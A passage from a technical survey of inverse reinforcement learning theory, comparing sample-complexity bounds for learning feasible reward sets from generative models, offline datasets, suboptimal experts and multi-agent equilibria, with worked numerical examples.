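Metelli and colleagues left lower bounds for the other two inner distances, the gap in optimal Q-values and the loss from following the wrong policy, to future work. Part of the answer for Q-values follows from their theorem. An algorithm that guarantees an error of η in optimal Q-values also guarantees an error of 2η in entries, so for small η it needs at least on the order of

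H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/η²

samples. The best upper bound from the same results comes from running US-IRL with ε = η/H, which gives H⁵ in place of H³. These arguments don't determine which power of H is correct.

Under the policy loss, the Hausdorff distance is already zero for a learner that knows the expert's actions, so there is nothing to bound. A useful result would have to concern the loss under the reward the learner selects, or the accuracy of that reward.

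Some later lower bounds concern single rewards, under stronger assumptions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so the frequencies of its actions carry information about the reward. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner has access to the environment. With n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no method can do better, up to logarithmic factors, if transitions are deterministic and the expert fits the model. Errors count more in directions where changing the reward has a greater effect on the fit to the expert's behaviour. The lower bound is local, meaning that it applies near a given reward and not just to the worst one. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation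 Learning* (2025) uses Fano's inequality to bound the probability of misidentifying a reward parameter from a limited number of demonstrations, as a step towards a lower bound for imitation.

For the feasible set, the 2023 theorem doesn't establish how many samples an easier problem needs, and the number could be much smaller. Suppose every action in the ten-state example has a single certain outcome, but the learner doesn't know this in advance. If 5,500 samples of an action all lead to the same next state, the learner can be confident that all other outcomes together have a probability below about 0.002. By the Lipschitz theorem, this is accurate enough for ε = 0.1. A learner that checked for this case could stop after about 2.6 million samples, whereas US-IRL would still draw 8.3 billion, because its confidence width doesn't depend on which next states it has seen. In such a problem, the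 number of samples per state, action and stage grows with H/ε instead of H²/ε², and the additional factor of S disappears.

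## Learning the set from trajectories or a fixed dataset

US-IRL can query every state directly, and its guarantee covers every entry of the reward. A learner that plays whole episodes or uses a previously recorded dataset sees only the states that appear in them. No such learner can match the entrywise guarantee, so the bounds for these settings use other distances, and some of them change what the learner must estimate.

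### States that rarely come up

Consider a three-stage task in which every policy reaches state x at the second stage with probability at most one in a million. In x, one action leads to s₊ and the other to s₋. The learner knows that the expert always plays a₁, but not which action leads to which state. Suppose the reward in x is −1 for a₁ and 1 for a₂, and the last-stage reward is 1 in s₊ and −1 in s₋. If a₁ leads to s₊, both actions have value 0 and the reward is feasible. If a₁ leads to s₋, a₂ is better by 4, and all four entries have to move to 0 before the actions tie. The two possible feasible sets are therefore 1 apart, which is the maximum.

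No estimate can be closer than 1/2 to both sets, and until the learner visits x, its data look the same in both cases. To achieve an error below 1/2 with probability 95% in each case, the learner must reduce the chance of never visiting x to 10%, which takes about 2.3 million episodes. In other tasks x is even rarer, or no policy reaches it, so no fixed number of episodes is enough for every task in the class.

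A mistake about x hardly matters to an agent that starts at the beginning, however. Zhao and colleagues use an inner distance that takes this into account. For a policy π, let Vₕ(s; r) be its value in state s at stage h under reward r. The distance is

d^π(r, r̂) = maxₕ E|Vₕ(sₕ; r) − Vₕ(sₕ; r̂)|,

where the expectation is over the states sₕ that π visits at stage h. A stronger version, d^all, is the largest value of d^π over all policies, so it weights errors by the visits of whichever policy makes them largest. Both versions use the true transition probabilities. A state that no policy reaches has no effect on either.

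### Comparing rewards that have the same parameters

The formula for feasible rewards turns values V and penalties A into a reward. Putting the estimated transitions and expert actions into the same formula gives an estimated map from (V, A) to rewards. Zhao and colleagues compare the two maps at the same parameters:

D(R, R̂) = max d(R(V, A), R̂(V, A)) over all allowed pairs (V, A),

where R is the true map, R̂ is the estimated one, and d is either d^π or d^all. In the example, guessing wrongly about x changes the rewards there by |V₃(s₊) − V₃(s₋)|, which is at most 2. No policy reaches x more than once in a million episodes, so D is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶, even though the Hausdorff distance based on entries is 1.

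The Hausdorff distance matches each reward with the nearest one in the other set. The reward with the same parameters is one candidate, so for any given inner distance, D is at least as large as the Hausdorff distance between the sets that the two maps generate. D can be strictly larger, for example when the inner distance depends only on the first-stage reward of a single action. Even a learner that is quite wrong about where that action leads can reproduce any value of that entry by choosing a different V, so the Hausdorff distance is zero. With V held fixed, the entries differ, and Zhao and colleagues show that D can be 1/2 or more.

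D also detects errors that the criterion in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* misses once the learner knows the expert's actions. For example, if every action leads to state 1 but the learner believes that every action leads to state 2, D with d^all is at least 1. Their analysis gives AceIRL a rate of H⁴S²A/ε² episodes under its original criterion, including the factor of S missing from its published proof.

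### Pessimism about rewards

Their algorithm for fixed datasets is Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP). The dataset contains K episodes played by some behaviour policy, which may be the expert's. At every step, it also records either an action drawn from the expert's policy or whether the expert ever plays the action just taken.

RLP estimates the transition probabilities and the expert's actions by counting. It then computes each reward from the formula and subtracts a penalty b, which is large for actions that appear rarely in the data. With high probability, the penalty simultaneously exceeds the estimation error for every state, action, stage and parameter pair, so every estimated reward is at most the true reward with the same parameters.

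In the two-stage example from earlier sections, a₁ leads to s₊ with probability 0.6, but the learner estimates 0.5. If V(s₊) = 1, V(s₋) = −1 and the value at the start is V₁, the true probability gives r₁(a₁) = V₁ − 0.2. The estimate gives r₁(a₁) = V₁, which is 0.2 too high because the learner underestimates the expected value of the next state. A penalty of at least 0.2 removes the excess.

Keeping the estimates low guarantees that they are safe to optimise. Let r be a feasible reward, r̂ its estimate and π̂ an optimal policy under r̂. Suppose d^π(r, r̂) is at most ε when π is the expert's policy. Then

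value of π̂ under r ≥ value of π̂ under r̂ ≥ value of the expert under r̂ ≥ value of the expert under r − ε.

The first inequality holds because r̂ never exceeds r, the second because π̂ is optimal under r̂, and the third by the assumption on the distance. Since the expert is optimal under r, π̂ is at most ε worse than optimal under r. Accuracy along the expert's path is therefore enough for every feasible reward. Without the first inequality, r̂ could be far too high for an action that the expert never takes, and π̂ might take that action.

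This guarantee can hold even when the learner has found out little. If the dataset contains only the expert's episodes, the penalty on every untried action is of order H, so optimising the estimated reward mostly means copying the expert.

### How well the data must cover a policy

RLP's accuracy depends on a policy chosen for evaluation and on how often the behaviour policy goes where that policy goes. Let d^eval and d^b be the probabilities with which the two policies visit a given state and action at a given stage. The coverage condition is

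(1/(HS)) Σ d^eval(s, a)/d^b(s, a) ≤ C\*,

where the sum runs over all states, actions and stages, and 0/0 counts as 0. If the behaviour policy never takes an action that the evaluation policy takes, the sum is infinite and there is no guarantee. If both policies are the same deterministic policy, each ratio is 1 or 0/0, so C\* = 1 is enough.

Random behaviour can give very poor coverage. Suppose an agent must choose the right one of four actions at each of 12 stages to stay on a path, and the evaluation policy always does. A uniformly random policy gets all 12 choices right with probability 4⁻¹², so the ratio at the last stage alone is about 17 million. With ten states, C\* is about 186,000.

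The number of episodes that RLP needs is

Õ(H⁴S·C\*·log N/ε² + H²S·C\*/(π_min·ε)).

Here log N measures how many value functions the parameters allow. If every V is allowed, log N is of order S and the main term is H⁴S²C\*/ε². For a restricted family, log N can be much smaller. The second term accounts for expert actions that the learner might miss, where π_min is the smallest probability the expert gives to any action it plays. This term disappears if the learner gets yes-or-no answers.

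If the evaluation policy is the expert's and the rewards lie between −1 and 1, the main term improves to H³S·C\*·log N/ε². The proof bounds the sum of the variances of the next state's value along an episode by order H², whereas bounding each stage separately would give H³. This version also needs no minimum probability, because it weights each action by how often the expert takes it. Under the Hausdorff distance, missing one rare action could put the estimated set at the maximum distance from the true one.

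For comparison, Lazzati and colleagues cite an offline algorithm that finds a good policy for a single known reward in H³SC\*/ε² episodes, under a similar coverage condition. Covering all parameters therefore adds a factor of S, as it did with a generative model. Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning in this setting.

Their lower bound for fixed datasets is Ω(H²S·C\*·min{S, A}/ε²). When there are at least as many actions as states, the upper bound has the same dependence on S, C\* and ε but is larger by a factor of H². When there are fewer actions than states, as in most problems, the gap grows by a further factor of S/A. They attribute the min{S, A} term to technicalities in the construction. The lower bound is for algorithms that succeed with probability 2/3, so it doesn't show how the number of samples needed depends on δ.

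### Exploring before learning

A learner that can play episodes can create its own coverage. Reward Learning with Exploration (RLE) first uses reward-free exploration to find a behaviour policy that covers all other policies reasonably well. For any deterministic policy, the sum of the ratios is at most of order HSA, which corresponds to C\* = A. RLE then collects episodes with this behaviour policy and runs RLP on a subsample of them.

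Replacing C\* with A in RLP's bound gives a main term of

Õ(H⁴SA·log N/ε²),

or H⁴S²A/ε² for all parameters. The guarantee is for d^all, so it covers every policy at once. The lower bound is Ω(H³SA·min{S, A}/ε²), which leaves a gap of H when there are at least as many actions as states.

The theorem applies only if ε is at most about H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. With ten states, four actions and 12 stages, this is 5 × 10⁻²⁰. The restriction ensures that the first phase, exploration, needs fewer episodes than the second. At ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the main term is 8 × 10⁸ episodes, but the formula for the exploration phase gives 10¹⁶. The rate is therefore informative for extremely small ε but of little use at the accuracies anyone would want in practice.

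Bounds for reward-free exploration may indicate the correct rate. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) cites a lower bound of H²S²A/ε² episodes when transition probabilities are the same at every stage, and an earlier conjecture that letting them vary by stage adds one factor of H. This lower bound contains S² with no minimum over S and A, so the minimum in the IRL bound could plausibly be a weakness of the proof.

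### What a dataset leaves undetermined

More episodes don't help with an action that the behaviour policy never takes. In the two-stage example, suppose the dataset contains so many expert episodes that the learner knows exactly that a₁ leads to s₊ with probability 0.6. The expert never plays a₂ at the start, so the chance q that a₂ leads to s₊ could be anything from 0 to 1. A reward is feasible if a₁ is optimal in the last stage and

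r₁(a₁) − r₁(a₂) + (0.6 − q)·(V(s₊) − V(s₋)) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is a₁'s advantage over a₂. It changes linearly with q, so its extremes are at q = 0 and q = 1. In the table, V(s₊) = 1 and V(s₋) = 0.

| r₁(a₁) | r₁(a₂) | Advantage of a₁ if q = 0 | Advantage of a₁ if q = 1 | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | Yes, for every q |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Depends on q |
| 0 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −1.1 | No, for every q |

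Problems with q = 0 and q = 1 produce the same data, but the reward in the middle row is feasible in only one of them, so no algorithm can learn the feasible set from this dataset. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the behaviour policy never visits a state that some policy can reach.

They replace the feasible set with two sets that the data determine. The inner set contains the rewards that are feasible under every transition model that matches the true one at every state-action pair the behaviour policy visits. The outer set contains the rewards that are feasible under at least one such model. The true feasible set lies between the two, and all three are equal if the data cover every state-action pair. In the table, the top row belongs to both sets, the middle row only to the outer set, and the bottom row to neither.

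No learnable inner or outer set can be tighter. The data are the same whether q = 0 or q = 1, so an algorithm that included the middle row's reward in its inner set would also include it when q = 1, where it is infeasible. Leaving this reward out of the outer set would likewise be wrong when q = 0, where it is feasible.

The feasible set here is based on total return from the start. The stricter definition, which requires the expert to be optimal in every state, would make the inner set almost useless. In a state missing from the data, the expert could prefer any action, and that action could lead anywhere. To be feasible in every case, a reward has to make all actions there equally good and all later states equally valuable. If the behaviour policy misses at least one state at every stage, the expert's actions and all actions in the missed states must have the same fixed reward from the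 second stage on, which gives no information about why one state might be better than another.

Data from the expert alone limit the inner set even with the looser definition. In the example, a reward belongs to the inner set only if r₁(a₁) exceeds r₁(a₂) by enough to make up for the worst possible q. This margin is never negative, so the expert's action must have at least as high an immediate reward as the alternative. Lazzati and colleagues prove this in general for a deterministic expert. Under any reward in the inner set, the expert therefore never gives up immediate reward to reach a better state later. In their view, this brings IRL close to copying behaviour.

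This limit disappears if the learner knows the other action's transition probabilities and they differ from those of the expert's action. If the learner knows that q = 0.4, the reward in the middle row belongs to the inner set, even though a₂ gives a larger immediate reward. Lazzati and colleagues therefore assume two datasets, one from the expert and one from a behaviour policy that also tries other actions.

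### Estimating the inner and outer sets

Their first algorithm is IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data). It takes the expert's actions and visited states from the expert's dataset, estimates transition probabilities from the other dataset, and substitutes these estimates into the definitions of the two sets. To test a reward, it computes the highest and lowest Q-values over all ways of filling in the missing transitions. This takes on the order of HS²A steps.

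The error is again a Hausdorff distance, but it uses a different distance between individual rewards. At each stage, this distance adds the average gap between the two rewards' entries, weighted by the behaviour policy's visits, to the largest gap among the combinations it never visits. The sum over stages is divided by the largest absolute entry of either reward, because the rewards are unbounded. The error on unvisited combinations can be exactly zero because the inner and outer sets don't depend on the transition probabilities there.

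Let Z be the number of combinations of state, action and stage that the behaviour policy visits with positive probability, and let ρ be the smallest of those probabilities. IRLO needs

Õ(H³Z·log(1/δ)·(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² + log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − ρ)))

episodes from the behaviour policy. Z is at most SAH, so the first term is at most of order H⁴S²A/ε² for fixed δ. The second term is for discovering which combinations the policy visits at all. The expert's dataset only has to show every state that the expert visits, so its size doesn't depend on ε. If the rarest state comes up once in a thousand episodes, for example, about 4,600 episodes show it with probability 99%.

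As with an expert's rare actions, the learner can't determine ρ from its data. Lazzati and colleagues suggest treating every combination with probability below a threshold as unvisited. For the stricter inner distance that uses the largest gap at each stage, the sample requirement then depends on the threshold instead of ρ, but the inner and outer sets fit less tightly.

IRLO's estimates approach the correct sets as the data grow, but with finite data they can wrongly include or exclude rewards. Suppose the learner estimates a₁'s probability of reaching s₊ as 0.65 when it is 0.6, V(s₊) exceeds V(s₋) by 1, and r₁(a₁) exceeds r₁(a₂) by 0.37. In the worst case, q = 1, the estimated advantage of a₁ is 0.37 − 0.35 = 0.02, so IRLO puts the reward in the inner set. The true advantage is 0.37 − 0.4 = −0.03, so the reward does not belong there.

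PIRLO, the pessimistic version, considers every transition model that is plausible given the data. If the plausible range for the 0.6 is from 0.55 to 0.75, the advantage could be as low as 0.37 − 0.45 = −0.08, and PIRLO leaves the reward out. It keeps a reward in the outer set unless every plausible model makes it infeasible. If the expert's dataset is large enough to show every state that the expert visits, then with high probability the inner set contains only feasible rewards and the outer set contains all of them, however small the behaviour policy's dataset. (Testing against one model at a time would be hard to compute, so PIRLO lets the two sides of each inequality use different models. This makes the inner set smaller and the outer set larger, which preserves the guarantee.)

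The algorithm can thus sort any proposed reward into feasible, infeasible or undecided, and Lazzati and colleagues tried this on highway driving data. The requirement that the inner set contain only feasible rewards is not enough by itself, since an empty set satisfies it. PIRLO must also be accurate, and its sample bound has the additional term

H⁶·log(1/δ)·(log(1/δ) + S)/(ρ_E·ε²),

where ρ_E is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits any combination that the expert visits. They prove no lower bound, so it is unclear whether this term is necessary.

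RLP applies pessimism by lowering individual rewards. An agent that optimises one of these estimated rewards is nearly optimal under the true reward with the same parameters, but the expert may be only approximately optimal under the estimated reward. PIRLO instead restricts which rewards it accepts, without altering their values. As a result, given enough expert data, the expert is with high probability exactly optimal under every reward in PIRLO's inner set.

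### The rates side by side

The table leaves out logarithms, the dependence on δ and any terms that grow more slowly than 1/ε². "Paired" means that the distance compares rewards with the same parameters, and "nearest" means the Hausdorff distance.

| Algorithm | Access | Distance | Rate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-IRL | Generative model | Largest entrywise gap, nearest | H³S²A/ε² samples | Minimum probability if the expert randomises |
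| RLP | Fixed dataset with expert feedback | Value gap on a chosen policy's visits, paired | H⁴S²C\*/ε² episodes | Data cover the chosen policy |
| RLP, evaluated on the expert | Fixed dataset with expert feedback | Value gap on the expert's visits, paired | H³S²C\*/ε² episodes | Data cover the expert, rewards in [−1, 1] |
| RLE | Whole episodes with expert feedback | Value gap on the worst policy's visits, paired | H⁴S²A/ε² episodes | Extremely small ε |
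| IRLO | Fixed datasets from the expert and a behaviour policy | Entrywise gap on the behaviour policy's visits, nearest, for the inner and outer sets | H⁴S²A/ε² episodes | Deterministic expert whose actions the behaviour policy sometimes plays |
| PIRLO | Same as IRLO | Same as IRLO | H⁴S²A/ε² + H⁶S/(ρ_E·ε²) episodes | Same as IRLO |

US-IRL's rate is smaller than RLE's by a factor of H because the two use different units. US-IRL's rate counts single transitions and measures errors in single entries, while RLE's counts episodes and measures errors in value. An entrywise error of ε/H guarantees a value error of ε, and US-IRL achieves it with H⁵S²A/ε² transitions, the same number that RLE's H⁴S²A/ε² episodes contain. Giving up the generative model therefore doesn't worsen the leading term of the bound for RLE, but the learner loses accuracy in states that hardly any policy visits.

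Some offline guarantees limit only spurious rewards and don't ensure that the estimated set includes every feasible reward. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024) estimates a feasible set from N expert trajectories in discounted tasks. Under any reward in the estimated set, the expert falls short of the best behaviour within a confidence set by at most Õ(√(SA/N)), plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the length of the trajectories. This corresponds to about SA/ε² trajectories, far fewer than the rates in the table require, but a set containing only the zero reward would also meet the guarantee.

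## Suboptimal, multiple and interacting experts

The results so far assume a single expert who acts optimally. A racing team can also watch its test drivers and trainees, however, and it may know roughly how far they fall short of its best driver. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what such extra demonstrations add. (Their preprint had the title *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*.)

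### An optimal expert and weaker ones

The learner observes one optimal expert and several weaker ones. For each weaker expert i it also knows a number ξᵢ, an upper limit on that expert's shortfall. A reward is feasible if the optimal expert is optimal under it and

V(s) − Vⁱ(s) ≤ ξᵢ for every state s and every weaker expert i,

where V is the optimal expert's value and Vⁱ is the value of expert i. The tasks have no final stage, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor, so no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ).

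In terms of the formula for feasible rewards, a weaker expert's shortfall is the expected discounted sum of the penalties A it incurs, so this condition limits that sum to ξᵢ from every starting state. The new inequalities are linear in A and involve only actions that a weaker expert plays and the optimal expert doesn't.

In the paper's smallest example, the optimal expert plays a₁ and a weaker one plays a₂. Both actions lead to the same state, where the experts behave identically. The feasible rewards are those with

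0 ≤ r(a₁) − r(a₂) ≤ ξ.

Without the upper limit, the feasible pairs fill half of the unit square. The limit cuts off a triangle with sides of length 1 − ξ, leaving a fraction 1 − (1 − ξ)² of the pairs. This fraction is 75% for ξ = 0.5 and 19% for ξ = 0.1.

If the weaker expert plays a₂ only 10% of the time, its shortfall is a tenth of the difference between the two rewards, so the upper limit on that difference rises to ξ/0.1. A ξ of 0.5 then excludes nothing, and ξ must be 0.05 to exclude as much as 0.5 did before. So an expert who rarely makes mistakes is informative only if the learner knows that the expert is very close to optimal.

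These percentages measure volume and overstate how much ambiguity disappears. Halving a reward halves every shortfall without changing which policies are optimal. So if every ξᵢ is above zero, any reward compatible with the optimal expert meets the new inequalities once scaled down far enough. The weaker experts limit how much value a mistake can lose relative to the fixed range of rewards, but they don't narrow down which policies might be optimal.

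A lower limit on the shortfall gives a different kind of information. If the team knows that a driver is at least ξ worse than the best one, the zero reward drops out, because nobody falls short under it. Poiani and colleagues show that their formula carries over to this case with the inequality reversed. It also carries over to shortfalls that are known exactly, but the set is then empty if the two experts act alike in even one state, since their values are supposed to differ by the same ξ everywhere.

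### The cost of estimating the smaller set

The algorithm is again uniform sampling. Each query to the generative model returns a next state and one action from every expert. Let π_min be the smallest probability that a weaker expert gives to any action it plays, and let q be the largest ξᵢ divided by π_min. If q is at most 1, the sample complexity is

Õ(max{SA(S + log(1/δ))/((1 − γ)²ε²), q²S·log(1/δ)/(π_min·ε²)}).

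Poiani and colleagues prove lower bounds with the same two expressions, so uniform sampling is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors when q is below 1. The learner needs to know π_min in advance to decide how many samples to draw.

The expression with S² is the rate for a single expert. The proof of the lower bound reuses the hard problems from 2023 and adds weaker experts who copy the optimal one, so extra experts can't make the worst case easier. They might help on other problems.

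The expression with π_min arises because the learner has to estimate how often a weaker expert plays each action. For an optimal expert, it only has to find out which actions the expert plays. But if a weaker expert with ξ = 0.05 plays a₂ 10% of the time, r(a₁) can exceed r(a₂) by up to 0.5, and if it plays a₂ 12.5% of the time, the limit is 0.4. These two feasible sets are 0.05 apart, so a small error in the estimated frequency causes a small error in the set. Reducing this error to ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², whereas the policy term in the bound for US-IRL doesn't depend on ε.

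This extra sample requirement is rarely the larger one. With ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and q = 0.5, it is larger (ignoring constants) only if π_min is below about 1 in 5,000.

When q is above 1, the upper bound exceeds the single-expert rate by a factor of at least q², up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)². No lower bound matches this upper bound. At least part of the gap comes from the algorithm or its analysis. Once every ξᵢ reaches 1/(1 − γ), the extra inequalities exclude no rewards, so a learner could ignore the weaker experts and keep the single-expert rate.

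### When no demonstrator is optimal

Kim and colleagues do not assume that any expert is optimal. Each of their K demonstrators has a declared shortfall ξₖ. They compare policies by average discounted reward from the start instead of by value in every state. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. A reward belongs to the feasible set if, under it, every demonstrator k comes within ξₖ of the best policy.

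To test a reward, one looks for numbers v(s) that satisfy

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a,

(1 − γ)·(average v at the start) − (return of demonstrator k) ≤ ξₖ for every k.

The top line ensures that v is at least the best achievable value, so the bottom line limits each shortfall. All these conditions are linear. Each new demonstrator adds one inequality, and the set for all demonstrators is the intersection of their individual sets.

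A new demonstrator with declared shortfall ξ′ shrinks the set exactly when ξ′ is less than the demonstrator's largest shortfall under any reward still in the set. This follows almost directly from the definition and leads to a condition that is easy to check. Suppose the earlier demonstrators visited 50 state-action pairs between them, and the new one spends 20% of its discounted time on other pairs. A reward of 1/50 on each of the 50 pairs and 0 elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, while the new one falls short by 0.2/50 = 0.004. Any ξ′ below 0.004 therefore excludes this reward and shrinks the set.

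Kim and colleagues also ask how well the set identifies rewards that make the unseen optimal policy optimal. They measure the error by the gap, the largest shortfall of that policy under any reward in the set. Both their guarantees assume that the declared shortfalls don't exclude any reward the learner wants to recover.

**A demonstrator close to the optimum.** Let d and d\* be the shares of discounted time that a demonstrator and the optimal policy spend on each state-action pair. The gap is at most the L1 distance between d and d\* plus the demonstrator's declared shortfall. The same bound holds for any weighted average of demonstrators.

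**Demonstrators that expose every bad reward.** Let r̃ be a reward under which the optimal policy falls short by more than η. The condition is that there is a demonstrator k and a reward r′ that makes the optimal policy optimal, such that

- demonstrator k's shortfall under r′ is between ξₖ − η and ξₖ, and
- the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k is larger under r̃ than under r′.

Under r̃, demonstrator k falls short of the optimal policy by more than ξₖ − η, and the optimal policy itself falls short of the maximum by more than η. Demonstrator k therefore falls short of the maximum by more than ξₖ, which rules out r̃. If this argument holds for every such r̃, the gap is at most η.

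The latter guarantee requires no near-optimal demonstrator, but it is not enough for every correct action to appear somewhere in the data. Suppose an agent faces situation x or y with equal probability at every step, and the reward is ½ for the right action in each and 0 for the wrong one. One demonstrator is right only in x and the other only in y. Each earns ¼ on average, while the best policy earns ½, so a declared shortfall of ¼ is exactly correct for both. Swapping the rewards of the right and wrong actions still leaves both demonstrators earning ¼ out of a possible ½. The swapped reward therefore also belongs to the feasible set, even though the policy that is optimal under the true reward earns nothing under it.

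The gap also cannot be exactly zero unless some demonstrator has a declared shortfall of zero. Mixing a reward with a constant one reduces every policy's shortfall by the same factor. If every declared shortfall ξₖ is positive, any reward satisfies the inequalities once it is mixed with enough of the constant reward. Without an optimal demonstrator, the method can therefore limit the error but not eliminate it.

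Kim and colleagues choose one reward from the set by maximising the demonstrators' average lead over a baseline policy known to be worse. In the example with x and y, this would select the correct reward if the baseline were always wrong. The uniform policy, which they suggest when no natural baseline is available, would not help because it behaves exactly like the average of the two demonstrators.

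The experiments used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals. Demonstrator k knew k portals in one series, and each demonstrator knew a single portal in the other. The table gives the optimal policy's mean shortfall under the selected reward over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
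| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

A constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, so a good score doesn't prove that the selected rewards are useful. A test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, avoids this problem. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The test measured how often the learned reward scored a fully correct response above one with at most one wrong tool call. The average was 70% for the feasible-set method and 32% for maximum entropy, while a constant reward would score 50%.

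### If the declared shortfall is wrong

If the declared shortfall is too large, the set still contains every reward it should, but it also contains more rewards that it should not. This weakens Kim and colleagues' guarantees, because one adds the declared shortfall to the error and the other requires the declared value to be nearly exact.

If the declared shortfall is too small, the set can exclude the true reward, and more data won't correct this. Suppose the true rewards in the example with a₁ and a₂ are 0.8 and 0.2, so the weaker expert's shortfall is 0.6. Declaring 0.5 excludes this pair but keeps 0.75 and 0.25, which still make a₁ the better action. Declaring 0 leaves only rewards under which the two actions are equally good, so the learner treats the weaker expert's mistake as optimal. Neither case produces a warning, because a constant reward satisfies every upper limit and the set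 is therefore never empty.

Poiani and colleagues give three formulas for calculating a safe ξ without knowing the reward. Two apply when the weaker expert optimises the same reward under different transition probabilities or with a different discount factor. These two are valid but loose. For γ = 0.9, they exclude any rewards only if the transition probabilities differ by less than about 0.056 in L1 distance, or if the other discount factor is between 0.8 and 0.933.

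The remaining formula, ξ = c/(1 − γ), is for an expert whose action probabilities differ from the optimal expert's by at most c in L1 distance in every state. This ξ can be too small. Suppose a₁ gives reward 1 and keeps the agent in the same state, while a₂ gives 0 and moves the agent to a state where all rewards are 0. With γ = 0.9, always playing a₁ has value 10. An expert who plays a₂ 5% of the time has c = 0.1, so the formula gives a shortfall of 1, but the expert's value is about 6.6, a shortfall of about 3.4. The proof includes the immediate reward lost by a mistake but omits the later reward lost by ending up in a worse state. Replacing 1/(1 − γ) with 1/(2(1 − γ)²) corrects the formula and gives 5 here.

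When the shortfalls are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with large values and lowering them while monitoring performance on validation data. In the grid experiment, they declared a shortfall of 0.1 for every demonstrator, regardless of how many portals it knew, so the method can work without individual values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) instead estimates each demonstrator's skill from the data. This requires no declared shortfalls, but it assumes that people make mistakes according to a Boltzmann-rational model.

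### Experts who respond to one another

When several agents share an environment, the best action for one depends on what the others do. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) therefore replaces optimality with Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The feasible set contains every combination of reward functions, one for each agent, that makes the observed policies an equilibrium. Each agent's reward function must satisfy the single-agent condition when the other agents' policies are treated as part of the environment.

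The condition doesn't restrict what an agent would earn if the others behaved differently. Suppose two hunters can each hunt a stag or a hare, and catching the stag takes both of them. An observer sees both hunt the stag. The recovered payoffs below, an example from the paper, are feasible.

| Hunter 1 | Hunter 2 | True payoffs | Recovered payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
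| Stag | Hare | 0, 3 | −1, 2 |
| Hare | Stag | 3, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare | Hare | 3, 3 | −10, −10 |

Under the recovered payoffs, it is also an equilibrium for one hunter to hunt the stag and the other the hare. In the real game, the hunter left alone with the stag earns 0 and could get 3 by switching to the hare. Freihaut and Ramponi define the Nash imitation gap as the most any agent could gain by such a switch. If the first choice determines all later payoffs, the gap can be of order 1/(1 − γ).

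They state that this can happen with any algorithm that returns a feasible, non-constant reward, but their proof only constructs one bad reward. An algorithm could instead give each agent a reward of 1 for its observed action and 0 for any other. If the agents don't randomise, the observed equilibrium is the only one under this reward. However, like the corresponding reward for a single agent, it only encodes the observed behaviour.

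For n agents who don't randomise and rewards between −1 and 1, uniform sampling with a generative model has the bound

Õ(γ²S·A₁A₂⋯Aₙ/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)),

where Aᵢ is the number of actions available to agent i. The product counts joint actions, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have about a million joint actions in every state. The proof also misapplies Hoeffding's inequality in the same way as *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, so a guarantee for all rewards at once probably needs another factor of S.

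To make the observations more informative, Freihaut and Ramponi also consider agents who receive a bonus for acting randomly, with weight λ. In equilibrium, each agent plays every action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's expected value against the other agents. In their experiments on simple games, rewards recovered from such behaviour created no new equilibria without randomisation and correlated better with the true rewards. The bound for two agents is

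Õ(γ²S·A₁A₂/((1 − γ)⁴ε²Δ⁴)),

where Δ is the smallest probability of any action. A Δ of 0.1 multiplies the requirement by 10,000.

The bonus makes the equilibrium unique only if λ is large enough, a condition the paper omits. If two agents choose between two actions, each earns 1 when their choices match, and λ is 0.25, there are three equilibria, in which each agent plays the first action with probability 0.02, 0.5 or 0.98. Even when the equilibrium is unique, the data determine only each action's average reward against the other agent's usual behaviour, and many different rewards have the same average.

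Reproducing an equilibrium doesn't require estimating the rewards. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of demonstrations needed depends unavoidably on how well the data cover the situations that arise when one agent deviates. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, they show that simply copying the experts achieves the best possible rate when the learner can't ask them further questions.

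## Why the exact set cannot be learned in large state spaces

In the tabular setting, the number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set grows with S², and no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. A robot with ten sensors that each give one of ten readings has 10¹⁰ states, so S² is 10²⁰. With continuous readings, S is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee for any finite number of samples.

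Ordinary reinforcement learning also needs more samples as S grows if the states have nothing in common. Researchers deal with this by assuming that states share structure, so that data from one state carry information about others. In 2024, Lazzati and colleagues proved that the same structure does not make the feasible set learnable.

### Linear MDPs

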